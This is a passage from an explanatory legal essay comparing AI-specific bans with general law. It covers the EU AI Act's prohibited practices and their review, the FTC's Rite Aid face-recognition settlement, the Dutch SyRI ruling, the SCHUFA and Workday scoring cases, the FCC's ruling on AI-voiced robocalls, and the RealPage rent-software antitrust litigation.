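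For some victims, the ban may be harder to use than general law. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices requires only that a practice be likely to lead an average consumer to make a purchase or similar decision that she would not otherwise have made. As the Commission acknowledges, it does not require significant harm. If a chatbot tricks a shopper into a bad $30 subscription, she has a plausible claim under consumer law and almost certainly none under Article 5. The ban is broader in other ways, since it also protects people who are not acting as consumers and covers physical and psychological harm.

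### What legal force the guidelines have

The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices are not binding. *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the Commission's web page announcing them, reserves authoritative interpretation for the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Commission also warns that its examples are only indicative and that Article 5 calls for a case-by-case assessment. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives companies the same warning in *Prohibited practices*. The need for case-by-case assessment is striking in a list of bans, though it is greater for manipulation than for emotion recognition.

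In practice the guidelines will probably influence many decisions. The Commission wants national authorities to draw on them so that the same system is not treated as legal in Spain and illegal in Poland. A call center that follows the training example exactly can reasonably hope that its regulator will leave it alone. If a worker sues, though, a judge can reject the example because the act has only two exceptions and training is not one of them. The Commission has also kept the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines.

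The Commission approved a draft of the guidelines on February 4, 2025, two days after companies had to start obeying the bans. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025) states that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, all the language versions have been available since July 29, 2025.

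The European Commission also argues for interpreting the bans narrowly, because violating them interferes most with other people's freedom and carries the act's highest fines. This is a standard way to read laws with severe penalties, and it is fair to the companies. But it means that raising the penalty for breaking a ban may also narrow its scope, unless lawmakers spell out everything they want it to cover.

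### Who can change the list

Interpretation can extend a ban only so far. The act also requires the European Commission to assess every year whether the list of banned practices in Article 5 needs changing. The Commission issued the first resulting report, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, on May 20, 2026.

The act does not say when a practice deserves a ban, so the Commission inferred a test from the purpose of Article 5. A new ban requires at least that a practice not covered by the current list undermines EU values or fundamental rights, and that other EU law leaves a gap. If both conditions are met, the Commission can propose an amendment, but changing Article 5 takes new legislation, which the European Parliament and the Council, made up of member states' governments, must both agree to.

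The second condition favors general law, and at least two of the original eight bans might have been hard to justify under it. The European Commission writes in its guidelines that nobody could find a legal basis in the GDPR for collecting faces indiscriminately to build a recognition database. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that in 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority used the GDPR to make Budapest Bank stop analyzing emotions in recorded voices. But the Commission accepts that another law may cover a practice without dealing with it adequately, so how large the gap has to be is a matter of judgment.

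The list of high-risk systems in the act's Annex III is easier to change. The Commission can add a use by a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers granted by the legislature, although the Parliament or the Council can object. The new use must fall within one of the annex's eight existing areas, such as employment or law enforcement, and be at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, if doing so does not reduce people's overall protection.

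This division makes sense because a company whose product is wrongly listed as high-risk has to do more testing and paperwork, while one whose product is wrongly banned under Article 5 has to stop selling it. The EU's treaties also reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and a decision to outlaw a technology appears to be one. The drawback is that the part of the act dealing with the worst practices is the slowest to change.

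### What the first review found

The European Commission gathered evidence by asking the member states, holding a public consultation and reviewing reports of problems.

Most of the member states that attended a meeting in May 2025 saw no need to change the list of bans, and nine confirmed this in writing. Their main reason was that it was too early to tell. The bans had applied for little more than three months, and no authority was enforcing them yet. One country suggested a ban on AI systems for developing or spreading malware, but the Commission thought existing law on cyberattacks was probably enough.

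The consultation ran from June 6 to July 18, 2025, and drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society organizations. Most of the questions were about the rules for high-risk systems, and a few were about the bans. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new bans. The Commission reports that a significant number thought the existing list was sufficient, but it counted everyone who skipped the question as holding that view. The consultation is therefore more useful as a source of suggestions than as a measure of how many people were satisfied.

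For the third part, the Commission started with all 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 in a database run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The database is compiled automatically, largely from news stories around the world. Almost half the incidents fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. About a tenth concerned products like medical devices and self-driving cars, which the act treats separately. Others were only hypothetical, or involved deepfakes without a proper label. That left about 30%, or roughly 1,100 incidents, to examine more closely. Two thirds of these related to Article 5, and the rest to the high-risk list.

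News stories are a poor measure of how common a harm is, because they cover incidents like a fake video of a celebrity but miss the employee who never learns that software has been rating her mood. The Commission admits that the summaries were often too short to classify an incident properly, so it avoids exact percentages. Still, a database like this can reveal a type of harm that the law has missed.

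Many incidents involved AI systems that generate nude or sexually explicit images of real people, including children. The Commission concluded that the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities do not cover these incidents. Both bans require the system to distort somebody's behavior. If a girl's classmate makes a fake nude picture of her, the harm to her may be significant, but she has not been persuaded to do anything. Reading "manipulative" and "significant" broadly would not bring her case under the bans, because the condition about behavior would still not be met.

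The report appeared 13 days after negotiators for the Parliament and the member states had agreed to close this gap, and the newest incidents it covered were almost a year old. It may have put the evidence on record, but it did not prompt the amendment, and lawmakers who wanted to respond quickly had no reason to wait for it.

The Commission decided only to keep watching other practices, including financial scams, designs that make apps addictive, and emotion recognition outside work and education. Several respondents wanted a ban on emotion recognition in migration. The Commission replied that it had no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people there. Those rules had not started to apply, so nobody could have had such evidence. Waiting may have been sensible, but the lack of evidence does not show whether the rules will work.

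### Expiry dates, moratoria and lists that agencies can amend

An annual review has the weakness that nothing happens unless lawmakers respond to it. Three other devices change what happens if they do nothing.

A ban with an expiry date lapses unless lawmakers renew it. In 2019 California passed Assembly Bill 1215, which prohibited police from using face recognition with body cameras from the start of 2020 until January 1, 2023. The legislature did not extend it, so the statewide ban ended on that day. An expiry date is good protection against a ban that is no longer justified, but it can end a ban that is still needed just as easily, because opponents only have to prevent a vote on renewal.

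A moratorium is a temporary ban that gives officials time to study a technology. New York State adopted one for schools in December 2020, after a school district in Lockport had installed face recognition cameras. Schools could not buy or use biometric identification technology until July 1, 2022, or until the state's education commissioner authorized it, whichever came later. The law also ordered a study. The study was late, but the moratorium stayed in force because the commissioner had not yet authorized the technology. In September 2023, after receiving the study, the commissioner permanently prohibited face recognition in schools and let school districts decide about other biometric tools, such as fingerprint readers. The moratorium had covered both kinds of technology because nobody had yet worked out which was worse. A temporary ban can reasonably be too broad in this way if somebody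 has a duty to separate the good uses from the bad and the power to act on the answer.

Neither device helps much when a company redesigns its product to escape the definition. A list that an agency can amend works better. Annex III of the AI Act is such a list, although the systems on it remain legal. American drug law lets an agency extend actual prohibitions. When Congress banned particular drugs by name, chemists sold slightly altered versions. In response, Congress let the Attorney General in 1984 add a new substance to the list temporarily, without the usual lengthy procedure, when needed to avoid an imminent danger to public safety. The Drug Enforcement Administration now uses this power.

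San Francisco could similarly let a city department add new techniques to the definition in its rent software ordinance. If a vendor trained a model on competitors' records and then deleted the records, the department could respond within weeks, without a vote of the board of supervisors. This power would need limits similar to those in Annex III, such as a requirement that a new technique be at least as harmful as those already listed. Otherwise the department could eventually ban software that works from public data, which the supervisors deliberately chose not to ban. A landlord with ten apartments would also have to follow the decisions of another official body, and the ban would lose some of the certainty that makes it easy to obey.

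## How agencies and courts apply older law to a new system

If no ban names a system, somebody has to show that an older law already forbids what it does. The work is similar whether that law is about shopping, privacy or hiring:

1. Someone complains, or an agency opens an investigation.
2. The agency or court establishes that it has power over the party.
3. The agency or claimant matches the facts to each element of the law, meaning each condition that a violation requires.
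4. To do that, they obtain evidence of how the system works.
5. A court orders a remedy, or the two sides agree on one.
6. Everyone else with a similar system works out what the result means for them.

Any of these can be the hard part. For the landlord with ten apartments, it would probably be the agreement with her competitors.

### Rite Aid's cameras

From 2012 to 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of its stores. The software compared camera images of customers with a database of tens of thousands of people the company suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct, and sent an alert to employees' phones when it found a match. Most entries came with an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

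No federal statute dealt with face recognition in shops, so the FTC relied on the consumer protection half of its own statute, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- it causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury;
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

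The FTC clearly had authority over Rite Aid, a business that sells to consumers. It would have had more trouble acting against a nonprofit hospital that used the same cameras, because the statute mostly excludes nonprofits. The statute also exempts banks and airlines.

To establish injury, the FTC (2023) described in its complaint how often the software misidentified people and what employees then did. Nobody could calculate an overall error rate because employees had failed to record the outcome of about two thirds of the alerts, so the agency looked at where alerts occurred. In about eight months, the system produced over 5,000 alerts in stores more than 100 miles from the store that had added the person to the database. One person's picture set off over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles. Most of those alerts had to be wrong, and the FTC could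 tell this without understanding the algorithm.

Rite Aid employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In another case, they called the police about a Black woman, although they described the picture in the database as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". Other customers had to leave without their medicine. Rite Aid also used face recognition disproportionately in areas where white people were not the largest group. These areas had about 20% of all its stores but about 60% of the stores with face recognition.

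The second condition was easier to prove. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the software and instructed employees not to reveal it, so customers could not avoid a risk they didn't know about. A sign at the door would have made this condition harder to prove, though someone whose prescription was waiting inside could fairly say that she had no real choice.

The complaint covers benefits in a single sentence and does not estimate how much theft the cameras prevented. This was enough for the FTC because it accused Rite Aid of using face recognition without reasonable precautions, not simply of using it. Those precautions included testing the software, rejecting blurry photographs, training employees and keeping track of mistakes. The injuries look very large compared with the cost of these steps. Rite Aid's own files also supported the FTC's case. An internal presentation in favor of expanding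 the program mentioned only one risk, the reaction of the media and customers, and the first vendor's contract disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification.

But defining the practice this way leaves open whether a shop may use accurate, well-run face recognition, a question a ban would settle.

Rite Aid disputed the allegations about face recognition but agreed to settle, so no court ruled on them. The settlement, which the FTC announced in December 2023, bars the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. If it later uses a similar system, it has to tell customers, investigate their complaints, and stop if it cannot control the risks. The announced terms include no payment to the people its employees had wrongly accused.

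The five-year prohibition is a bright-line ban because Rite Aid couldn't escape it by showing that a new system was harmless. The case-by-case route can therefore produce a ban, but only on a single company. Bacon (2025) reported in *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business* that the chain shut its last 89 stores less than two years after the settlement, before the ban was due to end.

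The FTC's settlement with Rite Aid did not bar a rival pharmacy from installing the same software the next day, though the rival's lawyers would have advised against doing so carelessly. The law firm Perkins Coie's *FTC Signals Tough Line in First AI Discrimination Case Under Section 5* (2024) describes the case as the FTC's first to treat the discriminatory use of AI as an unfair practice. A rival could use the list of Rite Aid's failures as a checklist, but the list does not specify how many false matches are too many. EPIC's *FTC's Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023) quotes Ben Winters, a lawyer at the privacy group, who welcomed the action but added that the FTC "can only take it case by case" and that legislation was needed.

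### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is using its consumer protection powers to investigate two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News) and *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, Axios, 2026) covered the first formal demands in October 2026. With these civil investigative demands, the agency can compel a company to hand over evidence before it sues anyone. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to an Axios source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*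 (Curi, 2026).

One advantage of general law is that the agency could ask these questions without Congress first deciding which AI systems were dangerous, or even what the agency should look for. But a demand for documents is not an accusation, and it gives other AI developers very little guidance about what they may do.

If the FTC brings a case, the unfairness test may be much harder to meet than it was with Rite Aid. Millions of people choose to use these companies' chatbots and benefit from them, so one sentence on benefits will not be enough. The agency could again define the practice as a failure to take reasonable precautions. However, experts disagree about which precautions are adequate for the most capable AI models, whereas checking that a camera system recognizes the right people is common sense. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may also be considering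 deception, which would be simpler. The agency would compare what a company told customers about safety with what the company did, without having to decide how safe the product should have been.

### A fraud model that the court could not inspect

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) to look for fraud in social benefits, allowances and taxes. It linked personal records from several agencies, applied a risk model to them, and produced a list of people the authorities might investigate. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* reports that pilot projects ran for nearly a decade without a specific legal basis before parliament approved legislation in 2014, with hardly any debate.

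In March 2018 several civil society groups and two individuals sued the Dutch state, and a trade union federation later joined them. Unlike the FTC in the Rite Aid case, they were challenging a system that a statute expressly allowed, so they needed a law that ranks above Dutch statutes. *Regulating algorithmic decision-making one case at the time* (Meuwese, 2020) explains that Dutch courts can test a statute against a treaty but not against the country's constitution. The claimants relied on a 1950 treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 8 protects private and family life.

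Article 8 allows a state to interfere with private life if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary for a purpose such as the country's economic well-being. The Hague District Court accepted that preventing fraud was such a purpose. But on February 5, 2020, it ruled that the SyRI legislation did not strike a fair balance between that purpose and people's privacy, because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020, the court's English summary of the judgment).

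The claimants described SyRI as large-scale data mining, while the state maintained that it only compared existing records. The court could not tell who was right because the state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators. In most lawsuits a lack of evidence hurts whoever is suing, but here it hurt the state, which had to justify its interference with private life. The claimants' main complaint was that SyRI would stigmatize the people it was used on, but they did not have to prove that the model was biased, because it was enough that nobody could check whether the safeguards against bias worked.

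This big advantage depends on which general law the claimants can use. A tenant who sues her landlord under antitrust law gets no such help if she can't find out how the rent program works, and Article 8 mainly limits governments.

The remedy was also broader than in the Rite Aid case. The court declared that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect, so every Dutch authority lost the use of SyRI, including those not involved in the case. IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, an article for privacy professionals, counts the ruling among the first in which a court struck down such a system on privacy grounds.

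The SyRI ruling had less practical effect than the publicity suggested. According to Meuwese, only a handful of municipalities were using SyRI at the time, and a newspaper had reported that the system had not yet uncovered a single case of fraud. The government did not appeal, which may have been shrewd, because a higher court could have set more concrete limits. The district court explained why SyRI was unlawful in its existing form, but not what a lawful system would require. It also declined to order the release of the risk models from particular projects, and referred the claimants to the administrative courts for that.

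Meanwhile, the government was promoting a bill to let public bodies and private organizations pool data in partnerships. The groups behind the lawsuit thought the bill had the same narrow legal basis as SyRI. Parliament passed a version of the bill in 2024, and it took effect in 2025. The judgment therefore ended SyRI without stopping the state from authorizing other systems, and any challenge to the newer law would need a new case.

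### Who made the decision?

Rite Aid and the Dutch authorities acted on the results of systems they had chosen to run themselves. In many other cases, one company calculates a score and another acts on it, so each can say the other was responsible.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her credit score. The company told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

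Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an organization generally may not make a decision about someone solely by automated means if the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. SCHUFA, the credit bureau, argued that the only decision was the bank's refusal, so Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA.

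The judges held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges also worried that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in the law. The woman could demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how the score was calculated, while SCHUFA, which did know, would owe her nothing under the rules on automated decisions.

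Of the cases discussed here, this one had the most legal effect beyond its own parties. The Court of Justice's interpretations of the GDPR guide courts throughout the EU, so credit bureaus in Austria and Spain have to take the ruling into account. Its reasoning might also extend to companies that score tenants or job applicants, although the court addressed only credit scoring.

"Draws strongly" is a standard, however. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually decisive. If that is true of a particular lender, its use of the score may fall outside Article 22, and someone has to examine that lender's practices to find out. The Court of Justice also left the German court to decide whether German law on credit scoring met the conditions for an exception. The German court had expressed serious doubts about that when it referred the case.

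In February 2025 the Court of Justice went further in the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that the company had to explain clearly how it had used her data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. The ruling helps with the problem of evidence in every later case, which a ban on credit scores would not have done.

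In 2024 the German government proposed a more precise law that would have barred scores based on a person's home address or social media activity, but parliament's term ended before it passed. SCHUFA has since developed a simpler score, based on twelve criteria, that people can calculate themselves.

A federal court in California is considering a similar question about hiring software. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that he had been turned down for scores of jobs after applying through its platform. American laws against job discrimination apply to employers, employment agencies and their agents, and Workday is not the employer. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency because nothing indicated that it recruited candidates.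 But the court accepted that Workday could be an agent, since employers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others.

The European and American judges worked from very different legal texts, but both were willing to hold the company that makes the score responsible. The American ruling only allows the claim to go ahead, though, and Mobley still has to prove that employers handed over the job of screening applicants.

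Another dispute in the case, unrelated to software, is whether the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, as opposed to employees, bring claims of disparate impact, meaning a disadvantage that nobody need have intended. Mobley makes such a claim about the effect of Workday's tools on applicants over 40. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have decided that the law does not let applicants bring these claims. HR Dive reports that Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing Mobley's case, nevertheless allowed his, in line with a 2017 decision from her own district. In the latest ruling, on July 6, 2026, she refused to let Workday appeal on this point before the case is over, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

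Two weeks earlier, Lin had decided which other claims could continue. She kept the claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from the state, the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. If that view prevails, applicants elsewhere could sue software companies based in California under the state's discrimination law. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants but let those about Black applicants, women and people over 40 proceed, according to The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules*.

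In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to pursue the age claim as a group. She reasoned that the same evidence could show whether the system disadvantaged older applicants, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the central fact was how much weight the lender gave the score.

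More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit against Workday. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group and opposed separate nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday points out that the three features in dispute came from two developers, who trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also argues that no evidence shows its AI scored the people who joined. These are serious points. An applicant usually receives only a rejection email and doesn't know which features the employer used, so finding out whether the AI scored them requires records held by Workday and its customers.

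After almost four years, no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. A hearing on whether to break up the group suing Workday is due on March 9, 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). If Workday wins that hearing, each person would have to sue alone, and few people will pay a statistician to find out why they didn't get an interview. Federal agencies are unlikely to step in for them, because President Trump ordered the government in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement.

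### Artificial voices, an easy case

In January 2024, some voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary. On February 8, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, released a declaratory ruling that the existing law on robocalls covers AI-generated voices. The ruling took effect the same day. The agency had been looking into the subject since November 2023.

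The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 prohibits most calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person receiving the call has agreed to them in advance. The statute does not define "artificial", but the FCC had little need for a definition. Its *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) classifies AI-generated voices as artificial "because a person is not speaking them". One commissioner considered it obvious that voice cloning uses an artificial voice.

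Earlier decisions also supported the FCC's reading. In 2023, a federal appeals court described an artificial voice as one that might come from artificial intelligence. In 2020, the FCC had ruled that a call still uses a prerecorded voice if a live employee chooses which recordings to play, so a company could not avoid the law by making its system more interactive. Twenty-six state attorneys general supported the FCC's reading, and no commenter opposed it.

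The case was easy because the FCC only had to match one word in the law. It did not have to show that a call had deceived anyone or caused any loss. It acknowledged that some AI-generated calls may be neither deceptive nor annoying, but applied the law to those too. Congress had settled the question of harm in 1991, when it found that people consider automated calls a nuisance whatever they are about.

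The robocall statute is closer to a ban than to general law, because Congress had a particular technology in mind and prohibited its use without consent. The FCC's ruling is better evidence that a broadly worded ban can survive a change in technology than that existing law can deal with AI, although people often cite it for the latter. If Congress had written "tape-recorded" in 1991, the FCC would have found it much harder to apply the statute to AI.

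The law firm Wiley's *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) explains that robocalls with AI-generated voices remain legal after the ruling if the caller has consent and follows the other rules, such as identifying who is responsible for the call. The title of the FCC's announcement overstated the ruling by saying that AI-generated voices in robocalls were now illegal. A declaratory ruling can only explain existing duties, so the agency had to propose a new rule when it wanted callers to disclose that they were using AI.

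There are harder cases at the edge. Suppose a swindler phones an elderly woman and speaks to her himself, through software that makes him sound like her grandson. A person is speaking the words, so the FCC's main reason does not clearly apply, though the voice she hears is certainly not his. (Laws against fraud apply either way.)

A declaratory ruling has a clear advantage over a settlement like Rite Aid's because it addresses everyone who makes such calls, and the FCC could issue it without first finding a defendant. A court may still disagree with the agency's interpretation.

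### What "already covered" can mean

People who oppose new AI laws often argue that existing law already covers AI, and the FTC's leaders have insisted that the technology gets no exemption. They have a point, since none of these defendants got a complete defense from the novelty of its system or the age of the law. Workday argued that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims over age, but a company that sorted résumés by hand could make the same argument. If there is a gap in the law, it is decades old, and hiring software has only made it matter to more people.

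A law can apply to a practice for years without stopping it. If the FTC is right about the facts, the ban on unfair practices covered Rite Aid's cameras from 2012. The FTC says the company stopped in 2020 only because it learned that press coverage was coming. The agency filed its complaint more than three years later. A customer whom employees wrongly accused in 2015 could not have used the statute, because it gives private people no right to sue.

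People may know that an older law covers a system and still not know what it allows them to do. Later cases can fill in the details. That happened quickly with credit scores in the EU, where a German court could put its question directly to the highest court and get an answer that mattered in every member state. The other cases have clarified much less. Rite Aid settled, and the Dutch government chose not to appeal. In the Workday case, Lin would not allow an early appeal, and the parties could still settle before a higher court rules. Someone deciding in late 2026 whether to install face recognition in a shop can learn from the FTC's complaint but has no judgment to rely on.

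Legislators can help without banning anything. A Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims, according to Mills. The law leaves hiring software legal. A similar clause could treat a company whose software rejects applicants on an employer's behalf as the employer's agent. With that clause, Mobley would still have to prove discrimination, but he would not have had to spend the first part of his lawsuit arguing whether Workday was the right company to sue.

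## Proving a violation: rent-setting software under antitrust law and under bans

American landlords who use rent-setting software have faced antitrust cases and city bans at the same time. Both deal with the same product and often the same defendants, so it is unusually easy to compare what a claimant has to prove under each.

### How the software used competitors' data

RealPage sells three programs that recommend rents. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), a court filing explaining the government's settlement with the company, two of them took data directly from the programs landlords use to collect rent and track leases. The data included rental applications, new leases, renewal offers and tenants' responses, and occupancy forecasts. Landlords entered the data for the third program themselves, sometimes including competitors' private figures.

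Private data could affect a recommendation at two stages. RealPage used it to train models that predict, for example, how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment or a current tenant is to renew. The software could then use competitors' data again each time it priced the apartments in a particular building, a stage the Justice Department calls "runtime operation".

Suppose two similar buildings on one street both ask $2,000 a month, and one has several empty apartments. Its manager doesn't know how the other building is doing, so she might cut the rent to $1,900 to be safe. A program that can see both buildings' leases may find that the other one is nearly full and is renewing at $2,050, and recommend holding out for $2,000. The next tenant then pays $100 a month more than he would have. (The same data could also lead to the opposite advice, if the other building was quietly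 giving discounts.)

Besides objecting to the data, the Justice Department alleged that rules in the software, called guardrails, overrode the models in ways that tended to push rents up. It also alleged that competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's user meetings. According to The Real Deal (2025), RealPage replies that landlords often reject its recommendations.

### Proving an agreement

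Lawyers usually rely on a "hub and spoke" theory to prove an agreement among landlords who may never have spoken to each other. The software company is the hub, and its contract with each landlord is a spoke. These contracts are easy to prove because they are in writing. It is harder to prove the rim, which is an understanding among the landlords themselves. Without it, the contracts may be only separate deals between a supplier and its customers.

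Competitors can form the rim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy without talking to each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema manager in Texas wrote to eight film distributors with demands about ticket prices and double features, and each letter named all eight recipients. The Supreme Court found an illegal conspiracy because each distributor knew that the plan involved the others and went along with it.

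Renters similarly argue that a landlord who hands over private rent records presumably expects competitors to do the same, since letting them benefit from those records would normally be foolish. Morgan Lewis (2024), a law firm, reports that a federal judge in Washington State relied on reasoning like this when he refused to dismiss a case against Yardi, one of RealPage's rivals. Law360's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit* reports that in October 2026 the court largely rejected Yardi's attempt to win without a trial and let renters seek evidence from landlords.

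The argument is weaker against our landlord with ten apartments. She could plausibly say that she bought the program to save time and never asked where its numbers came from. A company with thousands of apartments, whose managers attended the user meetings, would have trouble saying that.

Part of the Justice Department's case does not require proof that the landlords agreed with one another. The department alleged that each landlord had agreed with RealPage to share private data and to use the software as designed, and that these agreements together harmed competition. The contracts prove most of the agreement, but the department must also prove the harm. In its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on a later settlement, with the apartment manager Willow Bridge, the department alleged that RealPage and its customers together had enough market power to harm renters in each local market.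 To win at trial, it would have had to define those markets and measure the customers' share of them. North Carolina's attorney general, for example, alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV.

A claimant who proves that the landlords agreed with one another may still have to prove that the agreement harmed competition. The judge in the Yardi case thought that price fixing by algorithm should be illegal per se, meaning without proof of such harm. The Tennessee court hearing the renters' cases against RealPage had suggested in 2023 that the arrangement was too new for that rule.

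### How much the software raised rents

The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim used records of which management companies had adopted pricing software to compare their buildings with others in the same markets. Companies with the software raised rents more in good times and cut them more in bad times, which is what a helpful pricing tool should lead them to do. But a model in which users of the same software coordinate also fitted the rents better than one in which they compete. The economists estimated that this coordination cost renters about $25 a month per apartment. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated a much higher cost of about $70 a month per apartment in buildings that used the software, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023.

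Both figures depend on a model of what rents would have been under competition, which nobody can observe, and a landlord's expert would attack that model. RealPage maintains that its use of pooled data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, as Fortune (2025) reported. That claim has some basis, since landlords often sign leases below the advertised rent, and a program that uses only advertised rents may recommend rents that are too high. Still, Calder-Wang and Kim's results are a good reason to think that the software raised rents on average, even though it sometimes lowered them.

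Researchers may never be able to isolate the bans' effect on rents. Software companies changed their products across the country while cities were passing ordinances, so rents in a city without a ban don't show what would have happened if the old software had stayed in use.

### Four years of antitrust cases

The news organization ProPublica published an investigation of RealPage's software in October 2022, and renters filed the first of their lawsuits within days. The federal courts combined many of these lawsuits in Nashville.

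The landlords' settlements there total $359,925,000, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website. Greystar, the country's largest landlord, agreed to pay $50 million of that. Anyone who rented an apartment in a building licensed to use RealPage's software between October 18, 2018 and November 21, 2025 can file a claim until January 29, 2027. The fund covers seven years but is less than a tenth of what the Council of Economic Advisers estimated renters lost in 2023 alone. Either that estimate is too high, or the renters accepted a small share of their losses to avoid the risk of losing at trial.

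The landlords deny wrongdoing, and the court approved the settlements without deciding who was right. RealPage is not on the website's list of settling companies. In October 2026 the judge refused to let state attorneys general join negotiations over a possible further settlement but said he would consider their objections to its terms, according to Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks*.

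The federal government and several states sued RealPage on August 23, 2024, and added six landlords as defendants on January 7, 2025. One of them, Cortland, settled the same day. Greystar settled in August 2025, RealPage in November and LivCor in December, according to the filings listed on the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc* page. Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments, settled in July 2026.

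RealPage's settlement with the federal government restricts the software in detail:

- When it calculates a rent, the software may not use competitors' private data, with narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train models on private data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from a lease still in force.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any limit on price changes must be the same for increases and decreases.
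- RealPage may not survey landlords for private data to use in its pricing software, or host discussions of pricing strategies based on such data.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

RealPage paid no penalty, admitted no wrongdoing, and had already made the promised changes to its platform, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025). The public could comment before the court decided whether to approve the deal, and one response was the American Antitrust Institute's critical examination, *Closing Costs* (2026). The judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). The settlement should help future renters but gives nothing to those who overpaid.

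RealPage argued that the federal settlement had left the states nothing to sue over, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. On October 2, 2026, the judge refused to throw out the states' case, as Nguyen (2026) announced for Oregon's Department of Justice in *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield*. Some landlords have paid the states. In June 2026, a judge approved LivCor's $7 million settlement with nine states, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

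A judge has canceled the March 29, 2027 date for the District of Columbia's jury trial against RealPage and several landlords, Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports. After four years, the cases have changed how the largest companies set rents, but none of these settlements resolves whether pooling rent data breaks the Sherman Act, so a small landlord in a city without a ban still can't look up whether the practice is legal.

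### What a tenant has to prove in San Francisco

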